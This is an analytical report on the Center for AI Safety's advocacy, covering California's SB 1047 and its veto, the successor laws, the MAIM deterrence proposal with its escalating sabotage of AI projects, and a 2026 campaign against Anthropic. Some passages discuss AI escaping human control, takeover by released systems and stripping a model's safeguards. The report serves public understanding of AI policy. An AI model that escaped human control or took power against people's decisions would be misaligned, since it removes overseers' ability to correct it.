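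In a letter of 23 July to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee, Anthropic (2024) wrote that it did not support the bill as written but would if legislators made all of its proposed changes. It wanted the state to require safety plans without dictating their contents. Under its proposal, a company would face penalties if it lied about its plan or failed to follow it, and would share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe.

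Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which safety measures worked, so officials could easily impose the wrong ones. Its staff had spent months writing their own safety policy and still found many ambiguities the first time they used it. Anthropic did not argue that developers should escape responsibility for what users do. It wrote that a laptop maker can't stop a terrorist from using its product to plan an attack, but an AI developer can train a model to refuse to help.

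This approach is weak because a fine does little to deter a disaster large enough to bankrupt the company anyway, and it does nothing for the first victims. But detailed rules are only as good as their writers' knowledge, and in 2024 people inside the companies had most of that knowledge.

The Assembly committee amended the bill on 15 August. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the final text.

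| Anthropic's request | Final text |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Done, but an existing agency and a new nine-member board took over some of its powers |
| Remove the rules on fair pricing | Done |
| Remove references to perjury | Done |
| Make the quality of the protocol a factor in judging "reasonable care" | Done |
| Limit enforcement before any harm occurs | Partly done; the attorney general could still seek court orders |
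| Remove identity checks on cloud customers | Not done |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident, not 72 hours | Not done |
| Leave contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Not done |

According to the Los Angeles Times (2024), Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. Calvin said California's large budget deficit gave legislators another reason to drop the plan for a new state office. Still, the changes closely match the letter, and critics have since accused Anthropic of weakening the bill.

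In Anthropic's second letter, written to Newsom on 21 August, chief executive Dario Amodei described the new version as about halfway between the original and the company's own proposal (Anthropic, 2024). Anthropic now believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but it said it was not certain and never formally endorsed the bill. It also blamed the bill's supporters for much of the opposition, because they had taken the burden on companies seriously only very late. On *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast in which Calvin debated a leading critic of the bill, the host called the amended version less ambitious but probably better overall.

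### The case for the bill

Supporters argued that the bill would make AI companies' safety promises legally binding. Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and other companies had already told the White House that they would test their models for dangerous abilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI had testified to the US Senate in 2023 that it was "vital" for developers of the most powerful models to follow safety requirements. But nobody could punish a company that broke its word. A law would also have held all of them to the same minimum standard. Without one, a company that spent months on testing could lose business to one that did not, so even a well-meaning developer had reason to hurry.

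Anthropic's letters strengthen this argument because Anthropic was one of the companies the bill would have regulated. The company wrote that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, that some had adopted no safety plan, and that others had been vague about theirs. It expected serious misuse to become possible in as little as one to three years and doubted that Congress would act in time.

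Geoffrey Hinton called the bill "a very sensible approach" and said the risks called for "legislation with real teeth". Yoshua Bengio thought it practical. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), a press release by the three co-sponsors, counts more than 70 academic researchers and more than 120 employees of leading AI companies as supporters. The employees were a small minority of the workforce, but they knew how their companies tested models and had little to gain from criticising their employers' position. Several unions also backed the bill, including the Service Employees International Union and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA.

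Calvin also warned the industry that if governments waited for a disaster before acting, they would probably pass a much cruder law. He called SB 1047 modest because it required no licence or government testing and imposed no liability on developers who had taken reasonable care.

### The case against it

Opponents disagreed about whether catastrophic risk was real, but most objected that the bill used model size as a measure of danger, would discourage open models, and put a state in charge of a national issue.

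A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that a small model built for a harmful purpose could be more dangerous than a large general one. The coalition also expected the threshold to be out of date within a year. Supporters reasonably replied to the first point that more computing power tends to make a model better at most things, so the largest models are the most likely to have abilities no one has seen before. Their developers are also the ones who can afford the tests. The objection to the threshold is harder to answer, since researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with fewer calculations.

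The strongest objection concerned open models. Meta lets anyone download its Llama models, and people then alter them in ways that Meta can't monitor. SB 1047 would have required a developer to take reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks from its model and from many of the altered copies. Gade and colleagues had already removed Llama 2's safeguards cheaply, so a developer who knew of their work could hardly claim that built-in refusals would keep a downloadable model safe. Meta warned that the bill would discourage companies from releasing models openly, which would hurt the start-ups and academics who depend on them.

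Supporters could reply that the law should work this way. If a model without its safeguards could help someone kill thousands of people, releasing it to everyone is itself the dangerous act, and the developer of a model that could not would have had little to fear. The disagreement is therefore about how likely such dangerous models are, and whether a company's lawyers would let it release a model without knowing if it was one of them, since a cautious company might have held back a harmless model.

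Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford professor who led the creation of ImageNet, also argued in an article that the bill would harm open development and academic research. Calvin said the article was wrong to apply the shutdown requirement to open models in general, because the bill exempted copies outside the developer's control. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, cited Li when she came out against the bill in August. Pelosi also thought it was too early for such a law and that Congress should write it. Calvin replied that California had already moved ahead of Congress on data privacy and green energy.

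OpenAI gave Wiener a similar argument and warned that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. Wiener pointed out that the bill would apply to any company that did business in the state, wherever its offices were. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which Calvin called perhaps the loudest opponent, told Wiener that the bill would hinder investment and weaken America's lead in technology. Some opponents also accused Hendrycks of a conflict of interest because he had co-founded Gray Swan, an AI safety company.

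The amendments did not win over the main critics. On 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) thanked the Assembly for its improvements but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill". Calvin noticed that the opposition had become louder as the bill became weaker. He thought this was because many opponents cared less about the bill's details than about the precedent, since other states might copy California and then go further. This is a supporter's account of his opponents' motives, but it fits the timing.

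### The votes and the polls

The Assembly passed the final version 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed 30 to 9 the next day, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a copy of the Wikipedia article on the bill. The legislature can override a veto with two thirds of each house, which is 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. The Senate had enough votes, but the Assembly was six short. California's legislature has not overridden a governor since around 1980, so few people expected it to try.

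The co-sponsors and CAIS both claimed the support of 77% of California voters. That figure comes from a poll commissioned by CAIS, in which David Binder Research asked about requiring companies to test AI models for safety risks. In a poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, only 28% were in favour and 46% were against. Its question described a new state agency, fines of tens of millions of dollars for small start-ups and the possible loss of jobs. Critics rightly called this wording badly biased, since small start-ups do not spend $100 million on training a model.

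The more favourable question had the same fault to a lesser degree, since it mentioned safety but no downsides. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, named the bill in its own polls of Californians and found between 59% and 70% in support. Most voters had probably heard little about SB 1047 before a pollster described it to them, so the polls are weak evidence of what Californians thought of this bill, though they are good evidence that Californians liked the idea of safety tests.

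### Newsom's veto

In his veto message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and gave three main reasons for rejecting the bill. He argued that because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, it could give the public a "false sense of security" even if smaller, specialised models turned out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that it would have applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of how people used it. Finally, he said the bill was not based on evidence about where AI's abilities were heading.

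He rejected some of the opponents' other arguments. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he thought a state law might well be justified if Congress did nothing.

Wiener replied that Newsom had criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. The two criticisms can be consistent, since a rule can cover harmless systems and miss dangerous ones, but they imply very different laws. To cover small models, California would have had to regulate the start-ups and academics that most opponents wanted to protect.

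The objection about use is also weaker for weapons than for harms such as bias, where a model that sorts job applications needs more scrutiny than one that suggests recipes. A general model that can help design a weapon can do so in the same chat window where it suggests recipes, so the developer has to test the model itself.

Wiener called the claim that the bill had no empirical basis absurd, because leading AI researchers had helped to shape it. The threshold of 10²⁶ calculations came from President Biden's 2023 executive order and was a guess about where danger might begin. Newsom was right that no study had established it. But the bill required the state to review the number every year, which partly answers his demand for a law that could keep pace with the technology. Wiener also complained that the governor's office had not raised these points in time to change the text.

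The veto message may not contain all of Newsom's reasons. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the "enduring power and influence" of the technology industry. Earlier in September, at a conference held by the software company Salesforce, Newsom had said he was worried about a chilling effect, especially on open-source developers. He did not name this concern in the veto message, though he wrote about the danger of holding back innovation. Opposition from Pelosi and other California Democrats also made a veto easier to defend. It is unclear from this evidence which consideration was decisive.

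### What became law afterwards

Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend "workable guardrails" for AI. The group included Li, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. It favoured a "trust but verify" approach, which Wiener followed in a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. According to a press release on the California State Senate website, SB 53 would turn the companies' voluntary commitments into law, which is how Calvin had described SB 1047.

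| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | More than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million | More than 10²⁶ calculations; most duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and advisers | Mainly employees who work on catastrophic risks |
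| CalCompute | Yes, if funded | Yes, if funded |
| Ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No |
| Annual independent audit | Yes | No |
| Identity checks by cloud companies | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose what they do, whereas SB 1047 would also have required them to act with reasonable care. A company with a weak but honest plan can comply with SB 53. For model A, the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53 is one twenty-fifth of what SB 1047 would have allowed for a first offence. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and contrasted its disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier bill. SB 53 also normally gives companies 15 days to report incidents, the deadline Anthropic had requested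 in 2024.

Newsom had objected to SB 1047 because it selected models by their size, but the law he signed uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. It also leaves out the small, specialised models that had worried him. The choice of models therefore can't have been enough to stop him signing a bill. The two bills differ more in what they demanded of the companies.

New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June would have banned releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the text closer to SB 53. The act kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, a requirement Anthropic had tried to remove from SB 1047. It also creates an office in the state's financial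 regulator to oversee AI developers and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

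## What has the Center argued for since the veto?

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, Hendrycks's own writing shifted from state regulation to national security. In March 2025, he and two co-authors proposed that powerful states threaten sabotage to deter one another from racing to superintelligence. In September 2026, he argued that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction. Two months later, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, CAIS led the 2026 statement, a public attack on the company.

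### A strategy for superintelligence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats advanced AI as a security problem, like nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Schmidt had run Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI. The paper defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. It warns that a state might use such AI to dominate its rivals, that terrorists might use weaker systems to make weapons, and that people might lose control of the AI altogether.

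Hendrycks and his co-authors thought people would probably lose control of AI if they handed AI research over entirely to AI systems. If one AI could do world-class research at 100 times human speed, a developer running 10,000 copies would have, on paper, the equivalent of a million researchers. Even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of progress into a year. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton decided that anything above a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere would be too high. The three feared that officials in an AI race would accept a risk of 10% or more.

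They rejected three existing proposals. Leaving AI unregulated would also leave it open to terrorists. A voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the very abilities that would trigger it, and because nobody could verify that rivals had stopped. An American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence first, which a congressional commission had suggested, would provoke China to attack the project or take other hostile measures. Their alternative has three parts:

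- Deterrence: powerful states threaten to sabotage any AI project that aims at dominance.
- Nonproliferation: they keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and small hostile states.
- Competitiveness: each state uses AI to strengthen its economy and armed forces.

For nonproliferation, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that identifies the chips and their buyer, and inspectors would check that the chips were still in their declared location. A chip could also estimate its location from signal delays and shut down if smuggled abroad. The case for controlling chips rests on a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to train models and their benchmark results. That case weakens as researchers find ways to reach the same ability with less computing power, which was also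 a problem for SB 1047's threshold.

To keep weapons knowledge from spreading, they propose an international ban on releasing the weights (the learned parameters) of any model with the skills of an expert virologist. Companies would filter inputs and outputs, check who their customers are, and train public models to refuse dangerous requests. The paper's list of safeguards includes mandatory testing and clearer liability, which were also aims of SB 1047.

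The proposals on competitiveness include manufacturing more drones and making AI chips domestically, in case a crisis over Taiwan cuts off the supply. Hendrycks and his co-authors also want easier immigration for AI scientists and basic legal duties for AI agents. These ideas would appeal to officials who have no particular interest in extinction risk. The 2021 list of research problems was similarly meant for academics who weren't interested in that risk.

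### How the threat of sabotage is supposed to work

Hendrycks and his co-authors call their theory of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They modelled it on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which any attacker can expect to be destroyed in return. They argue that a state that built superintelligence alone would threaten every other state's survival, whether it kept control of the AI or lost it, so rivals have a strong reason to stop it. If rivals can detect the attempt, can sabotage it and have made clear that they are willing to, no government will expect its attempt to succeed, so none should make one.

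Sabotage could start quietly and become more violent if quiet methods failed:

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | reading a developer's internal messages; hacking staff members' phones |
| Covert sabotage | stealing model weights; secretly degrading a training run; making GPUs fail more often |
| Overt cyberattack | deleting code; disabling a data centre or its power plant |
| Physical attack | striking a data centre or its power plant |
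| Wider hostilities | attacking many data centres; threatening targets unrelated to AI |

The argument depends on a rival noticing the project in time, being willing to sabotage it, and succeeding, so moderate doubts about each add up. Suppose, for illustration, that each has an independent 80% chance. The rival would then stop the project only 51% of the time. A second rival with the same odds would raise the figure to 76%. A government that badly wanted dominance, or feared that someone else would get it first, might still take the gamble.

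Spies could probably find out that a large project exists. Hendrycks and colleagues write that one undisclosed flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging program Slack would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Spies would have more trouble telling when ordinary work becomes a bid for dominance, because the same GPUs can serve chatbot customers one week and do AI research the next, and AI takes over research gradually. According to a list of criticisms that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Claude "led" 26% of AI development tasks at Anthropic in 2026. A rival government would have to decide whether to act at 26%, at 60% or only at 100%. Hendrycks and his co-authors call setting such thresholds a "wicked" problem, meaning one with no clean solution.

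Waiting is also risky, because at ten times the normal pace of progress, a rival that took three months to notice and respond would face two and a half years' worth of advances. The paper's remedy is mutual inspection, perhaps by AI systems that examine a rival's code on site and report only whether it complies with the agreed limits. States would have to agree to these inspections, so MAIM would need some of the diplomacy that makes a moratorium difficult.

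The case that sabotage would work is stronger. Data centres above ground can't be defended against hypersonic missiles, and burying one would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still sabotage it. But sabotage may only cause a delay, because a developer with backups could resume training elsewhere. The paper compares covert sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium programme and delayed the programme without ending it.

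Defences could also improve. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an academic paper that compares MAIM with a race to build AGI, considers what would happen if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage. Only the threat of missiles would then remain, a situation that would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972.

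For a similar reason, they advise American companies to protect their models against terrorists but not to attempt security that would keep out the best foreign intelligence services. They argue that such security would take years, drive away the many Chinese researchers who work at these companies, and alarm rivals. The drawback is that without it, a rival could steal a model as well as sabotage it, and a government with a stolen copy might prefer to join the race.

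The most doubtful part of the argument is whether a government would really strike. Nuclear retaliation responds to an attack that has already happened, whereas under MAIM a state has to strike first, possibly at a nuclear power, over a danger that hasn't yet materialised. Hendrycks and his co-authors offer as evidence that leaders consider such steps the fact that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But it didn't do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

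Secrecy also undermines deterrence. The paper recommends cyberattacks partly because training runs often fail on their own, so the victim may never suspect an attack. But unnoticed sabotage can only slow a project, not deter the next one. Deterrence requires each side's readiness to act to be common knowledge. CAIS had tried to create common knowledge among worried experts in 2023. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore want states to spell out the steps of escalation in advance. They also want data centres built far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

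*Against racing to AGI* supports part of their case. It does not count MAIM as racing, because mutual threats would slow both sides, and it accepts that deterrence could prevent a race and its harms. Its main concern is military escalation.

Hendrycks and his co-authors claim that MAIM already describes relations between the AI superpowers. But they also write that companies are funding several projects to build superintelligence, and those projects would be obvious targets. Rivals may not yet see them as a threat, or may be sabotaging them in secret, but deterrence is not working in either case. MAIM is more convincing as a proposal for a temporary stand-off, during which states would have a reason to accept inspections, than as a description of the present.

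### Utilitarians as an insider threat

On 9 September 2026, Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, described a threat from inside the AI companies. Utilitarians believe the right action is the one that produces the most wellbeing, no matter whose it is. If AI systems can be happy and companies can make vast numbers of them, most future wellbeing could belong to AIs. Someone who cares only about total wellbeing might then accept human extinction, or at least some risk of it, to increase it.

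Hendrycks acknowledged that perhaps none of the people he named would endorse extinction. He worried more about how they would choose between certain human survival and a chance of enormous wellbeing for AIs. For example, if voters decided to limit the power of AI systems and keep people in charge, utilitarian employees who believed that AIs would make better decisions might be tempted to release systems able to take control.

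Much of his evidence concerns links between Anthropic's leaders and effective altruism, a movement that studies how to do the most good and whose members often sympathise with utilitarianism. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, shared a house in 2016 with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded two of the movement's central organisations and now works at Anthropic. Hendrycks also cites Andrew Critch, a Berkeley researcher, who estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and that about 5% accept it because they think AI will be fitter to survive.

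This is weak evidence for such a serious charge. Friends and housemates can disagree about extinction, and Critch's percentages are one person's estimates. Yet Hendrycks calls utilitarian influence a "severe insider threat" and suggests that the US government might block it once AI can do most AI research. Officials would then have to judge employees by their moral philosophy, which is a poor predictor of what they would do with an AI system.

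*Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a post that shared the essay with effective altruists, called it well informed and urged them to prepare an answer. Critics of the essay replied that utilitarians have good reasons to protect humanity, because AIs may feel nothing or may suffer, and an AI that escapes control would pursue arbitrary goals instead of anyone's happiness. They also pointed out that effective altruists worry a great deal about extinction. CAIS's main funder, Open Philanthropy, was close to the effective altruism movement, which supports their point.

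Hendrycks instead recommends "Eigenism", a theory in which people give more weight to the wellbeing of those they are more closely connected to, as parents do with their children. Critics objected that many people feel more connected to others of their own race or sex, so the theory could excuse prejudice. Hendrycks denies that it supports racism. Critics also complained that he treats an unwelcome conclusion of impartiality as proof that impartiality is wrong, although slave owners would have found its conclusions unwelcome too.

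He also compared utilitarians with accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible and in some cases welcome it as humanity's successor. He considered utilitarians more dangerous because they have more influence and sound kinder. The accelerationists he quoted included Guillaume Verdon, better known online as Beff Jezos. Ten weeks later, Verdon and Hendrycks both signed the 2026 statement.

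### The coalition against Anthropic

Anthropic's own staff were already criticizing it. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, one of the company's safety leads, answered that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, as Olson reports in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*. Amodei then published an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down.

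*The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic warns of recursive self-improvement but "races to build it first", uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and has weakened its pledges while lobbying for rules that suit it. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The introduction acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but says the signatories singled out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as a safety company.

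CAIS at first understated its part in the statement. Its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026), said that it had "joined" a coalition. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reported that CAIS had organised the statement. CAIS later confirmed this in its newsletter, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, which describes the statement as "led by CAIS". The contact addresses on the statement's website are also at CAIS's domain, although Hendrycks's name comes last on the list.

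That list grew from 92 names on 18 November to more than 1,000 by the time of the newsletter. It included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute. Both people who expect extinction and critics of talk about it signed. Several signatories had worked with Hendrycks or CAIS before, including Thomas Dietterich, who co-created ImageNet-C, and David Krueger, who had the idea for the 2023 statement.

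The 2023 signatories were now on different sides, and one of them, Amodei, led Anthropic, the company accused in the 2026 statement. Hinton and Bengio, the best-known scientists to sign in 2023, were not among the first 92 names in 2026, though CAIS may not have asked them. The new statement makes several accusations against one company, instead of a single general claim like the 2023 statement. It drew signers from groups that had been divided because people could dislike Anthropic's conduct for very different reasons.

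### What Anthropic told investors

CAIS's first charge is that Anthropic warns of recursive self-improvement while promoting it to investors as an advantage. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company publishes before it sells shares to the public, describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next. CAIS's newsletter quotes Anthropic as claiming that faster development was "strengthening our leadership position".

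Anthropic also warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society" if companies did not develop it responsibly, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The company added that it could not promise its safeguards would be adequate. American law requires companies to disclose serious risks to investors, so including both passages is not in itself a sign of bad faith.

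The charge is accurate about the sales pitch, but it conflates two stages of automation. In its newsletter, CAIS defines recursive self-improvement as AI building the next generation of AI without people. Anthropic was describing AI that helps its staff, which Hendrycks and his co-authors had distinguished in 2025 from full automation. That help is still substantial. Mint reports that Claude made more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026), the research organisation METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, largely because of AI.

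The signatories also accused Anthropic of using safety as a brand to attract investors. But the company warned investors that its position on safety could bring heightened scrutiny and "disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### The promise to pause

CAIS's best-supported charge is that Anthropic broke its pledge. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to train or release models above certain levels of risk without the required protections, as the Brazilian magazine Exame explains in *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026). Keeping that promise might have meant pausing while competitors carried on. In February 2026, Anthropic published a third version of the policy that dropped this unilateral commitment.

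The signatories wrote that Anthropic had "quietly" weakened its pledges. That is misleading for this change, because the company published the new policy and CAIS reported the removal of "a core safety commitment" in its newsletter issue *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, criticised the policy on other grounds, saying Anthropic had focused from the start on future catastrophes and paid too little attention to harm from the chatbots people already use.

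Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that slowing recursive self-improvement would be good, but that everyone could end up less safe if the least cautious developers caught up, according to Olson. This is its reason for avoiding unilateral pauses. Hendrycks made a similar argument in 2025, when he and his co-authors wrote that voluntary pauses by industry could not end the race between governments. His two positions can still be consistent, because a pause by one company might achieve little, and that company could still deserve blame for winning trust with a promise it later withdrew.

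On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei made a new promise that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control, the Los Angeles Times reported. The promise included no level of risk that would require a pause, so outsiders have no clear way to tell whether the company is keeping it.

### Lobbying on safety bills

According to Mint, CAIS accused Anthropic of trying to weaken bills in California and New York. In California, Anthropic did try to weaken the first version of SB 1047, and legislators amended it much as the company had asked. But opponents of the bill saw Anthropic's qualified approval of the amended version as siding with regulation. *E/acc Cancel Culture?*, a 2024 post on the blog From the New World, complained of Anthropic's "half-hearted support" for SB 1047 and called the company a suitable target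 for a boycott.

The evidence on New York is weaker. Governor Hochul's changes brought the RAISE Act closer to SB 53, the California law that Anthropic had endorsed, but that doesn't show who asked for the changes.

A federal bill that Anthropic drafted in 2026 further supports the charge. The draft leaked after the company shared it with a few congressional offices. Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 for the Action Fund, objected that the bill would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. thezvi judged the draft stronger than a competing federal bill in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than no law.

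thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes a defence by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government. Cimino wrote that Congress should override state law only narrowly and in exchange for a very strong national standard. Under the draft, he explained, the Commerce Department could ask a court to block a model if an independent evaluator found dangerous abilities and poor safeguards. He agreed that parts of the text needed work and promised to make clearer what states could still regulate. A single national standard would be convenient for Anthropic, but it could also be stricter than the laws of most states. The draft therefore shows that the company wanted to limit state regulation, while its motive remains a matter of interpretation.

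### Anthropic's answer and its defenders

Anthropic does not appear to have answered the statement directly. It did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). In September, a spokesperson had said that Anthropic had been calling for regulation for several years, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), an Associated Press article on what AI companies stood to gain from their warnings.

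Amodei came closest to a reply in an interview with CNBC on the first day of trading. He compared progress in AI to a car that used to travel at 60 miles an hour and could now do 200. He said Anthropic might choose to drive at 90 and use the rest of the gain to build models properly. Even in his comparison, the company would be going 50% faster than before, and METR estimated that its pace had doubled.

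Amodei had given a fuller defence before the statement appeared, in a long reply to Calvin that thezvi summarises. He listed sacrifices the company had made. It had delayed its Mythos model, filtered biological requests very aggressively, declined to sell to companies based in China and supported controls on chip exports. It had also refused demands from the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. According to The National, the government wanted the company to remove some restrictions on military use of its models, and the two sides were still in court in November.

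The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index for 2026 also supports Anthropic's claim to be more careful than its rivals. The company came first of nine and led in five of the six categories, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. But its overall grade was only C+, and no company received an A in any category. Tegmark, who chairs the institute, also signed the statement. The ranking and the statement are compatible, because the safest company in an industry may still not be safe. The signatories did not test Anthropic's models, so they were judging its conduct and choices.

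Other defenders point to Anthropic's governance. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint four of the company's seven directors, which should make it harder for shareholders to put profit before safety. Legal experts told NPR that this protection has a gap. The seven founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and holders of a majority of the voting shares back them.

Some critics of the statement did not want to defend Anthropic. On the day of the listing, The Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing* accused CAIS and its allies of seeking power themselves by having governments control chips and research. The chip controls in *Superintelligence Strategy* give that accusation some basis. But the piece also called the organisers a faction that wants to stop the race altogether. That description does not fit Hendrycks, who had rejected a voluntary moratorium, or the accelerationists who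 signed the statement.

In its newsletter, CAIS argued that safety organisations had criticised Anthropic so little because the company's leaders built most of the field and are "roughly its sole funder", so researchers keep quiet for fear of losing grants or jobs. The claim about funding is an exaggeration, since CAIS itself received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy and others. But the concern may become more serious, because Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Some researchers may instead have kept quiet because they think Anthropic is better than the alternatives. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) described the company's break with the safety movement as "acrimonious".

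### From legislators to investors

With SB 1047, the Action Fund tried to persuade state legislators, who could bind every large developer doing business in California. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. *Superintelligence Strategy* was written for security officials, who already have spies, export controls and cyberweapons and can use some of them without a new law. These officials keep most of what they do secret, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether they took the advice.

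The 2026 statement addressed investors and the public. Tegmark urged people to think twice before buying shares and risking "the lives of their loved ones". Investors can influence a company by refusing it money, but if one declines to buy shares, another can buy them. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion, the most ever in an initial public offering. The offering valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, and it ended its first day of trading at $1.75 trillion. The statement had no visible effect on demand, though nobody can know what the price would have been without it.

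The signatories addressed the public in different language from that of the 2023 statement. The 2026 statement warns of AI that could "concentrate power and escape human control" and accuses a named company of breaking its word, but it never mentions extinction. Extinction had been the least effective theme in the 2025 test of campaign messages, and a broken promise is easier to grasp. Some critics of the 2023 statement could also sign an accusation that a company broke its word.

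Anthropic's staff may have more influence over the company than either group. The signatories accused Anthropic of using its safety reputation to recruit those employees. Coxon's resignation had drawn far more attention to the dangers than most campaigns do. But the listing gave employees a stronger reason to stay. According to NPR, Anthropic's 5,300 employees together held shares worth an estimated $232 billion.

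## Does combining research with advocacy damage either one?

CAIS has lost some trust by combining research with advocacy, mainly among other people who work on AI safety, but there is little sign that the combination has distorted its benchmark scores. Critics say that Hendrycks had money or loyalties at stake in the policies he promoted, that CAIS exaggerates what AI can do, and that its campaigns will lead people to discount its tests. The first two complaints have some basis. Hendrycks co-owned a company that might have gained from SB 1047, and CAIS announced a forecasting result that did not hold up when an outsider repeated the test. The third is mostly a prediction, and companies that fought the bill have kept using CAIS's tests.

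### Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan

Hendrycks co-founded Gray Swan, a company that helps AI developers make their models more secure. It launched publicly on 16 July 2024, while SB 1047 was before the California Assembly. Three days later, Pirate Wires (2024), a technology publication whose founder works for a venture capital firm, reported that Hendrycks might have a significant conflict of interest. The Action Fund had helped draft the bill, which required audits of large AI models, and Gray Swan's products seemed suited to producing the data auditors would need.

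Gray Swan (2024) replied on 25 July that it held no position on the bill and would never become a compliance auditing company. It also announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire financial stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. He confirmed this on X.

The conflict was real, though probably small. SB 1047 applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have created few customers for anyone. Gray Swan also says it makes products for developers of every size. But a company can profit from audits without carrying them out, since a developer facing an audit might buy better security tools first. Gray Swan's promise about its own business therefore only partly addressed the charge, and the divestment addressed it better.

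The timing is harder to defend. Hendrycks gave up the stake six days after the report, when the bill had already passed the state Senate. If he had done so before the Action Fund began campaigning, opponents would have lost one of their easiest arguments. No public evidence shows that he shaped the audit rule to help the company, and people with no such stake commonly propose mandatory audits.

### Advising AI companies for a dollar

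Hendrycks began advising xAI in 2023, when Musk founded it, and Scale AI in 2024. *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* (Goldman, 2024) quotes him as saying that he had no equity in Scale and that it paid "12x my xAI role", or $12 a year instead of $1. He has also advised Meta. In 2026 he announced that he no longer advised AI companies.

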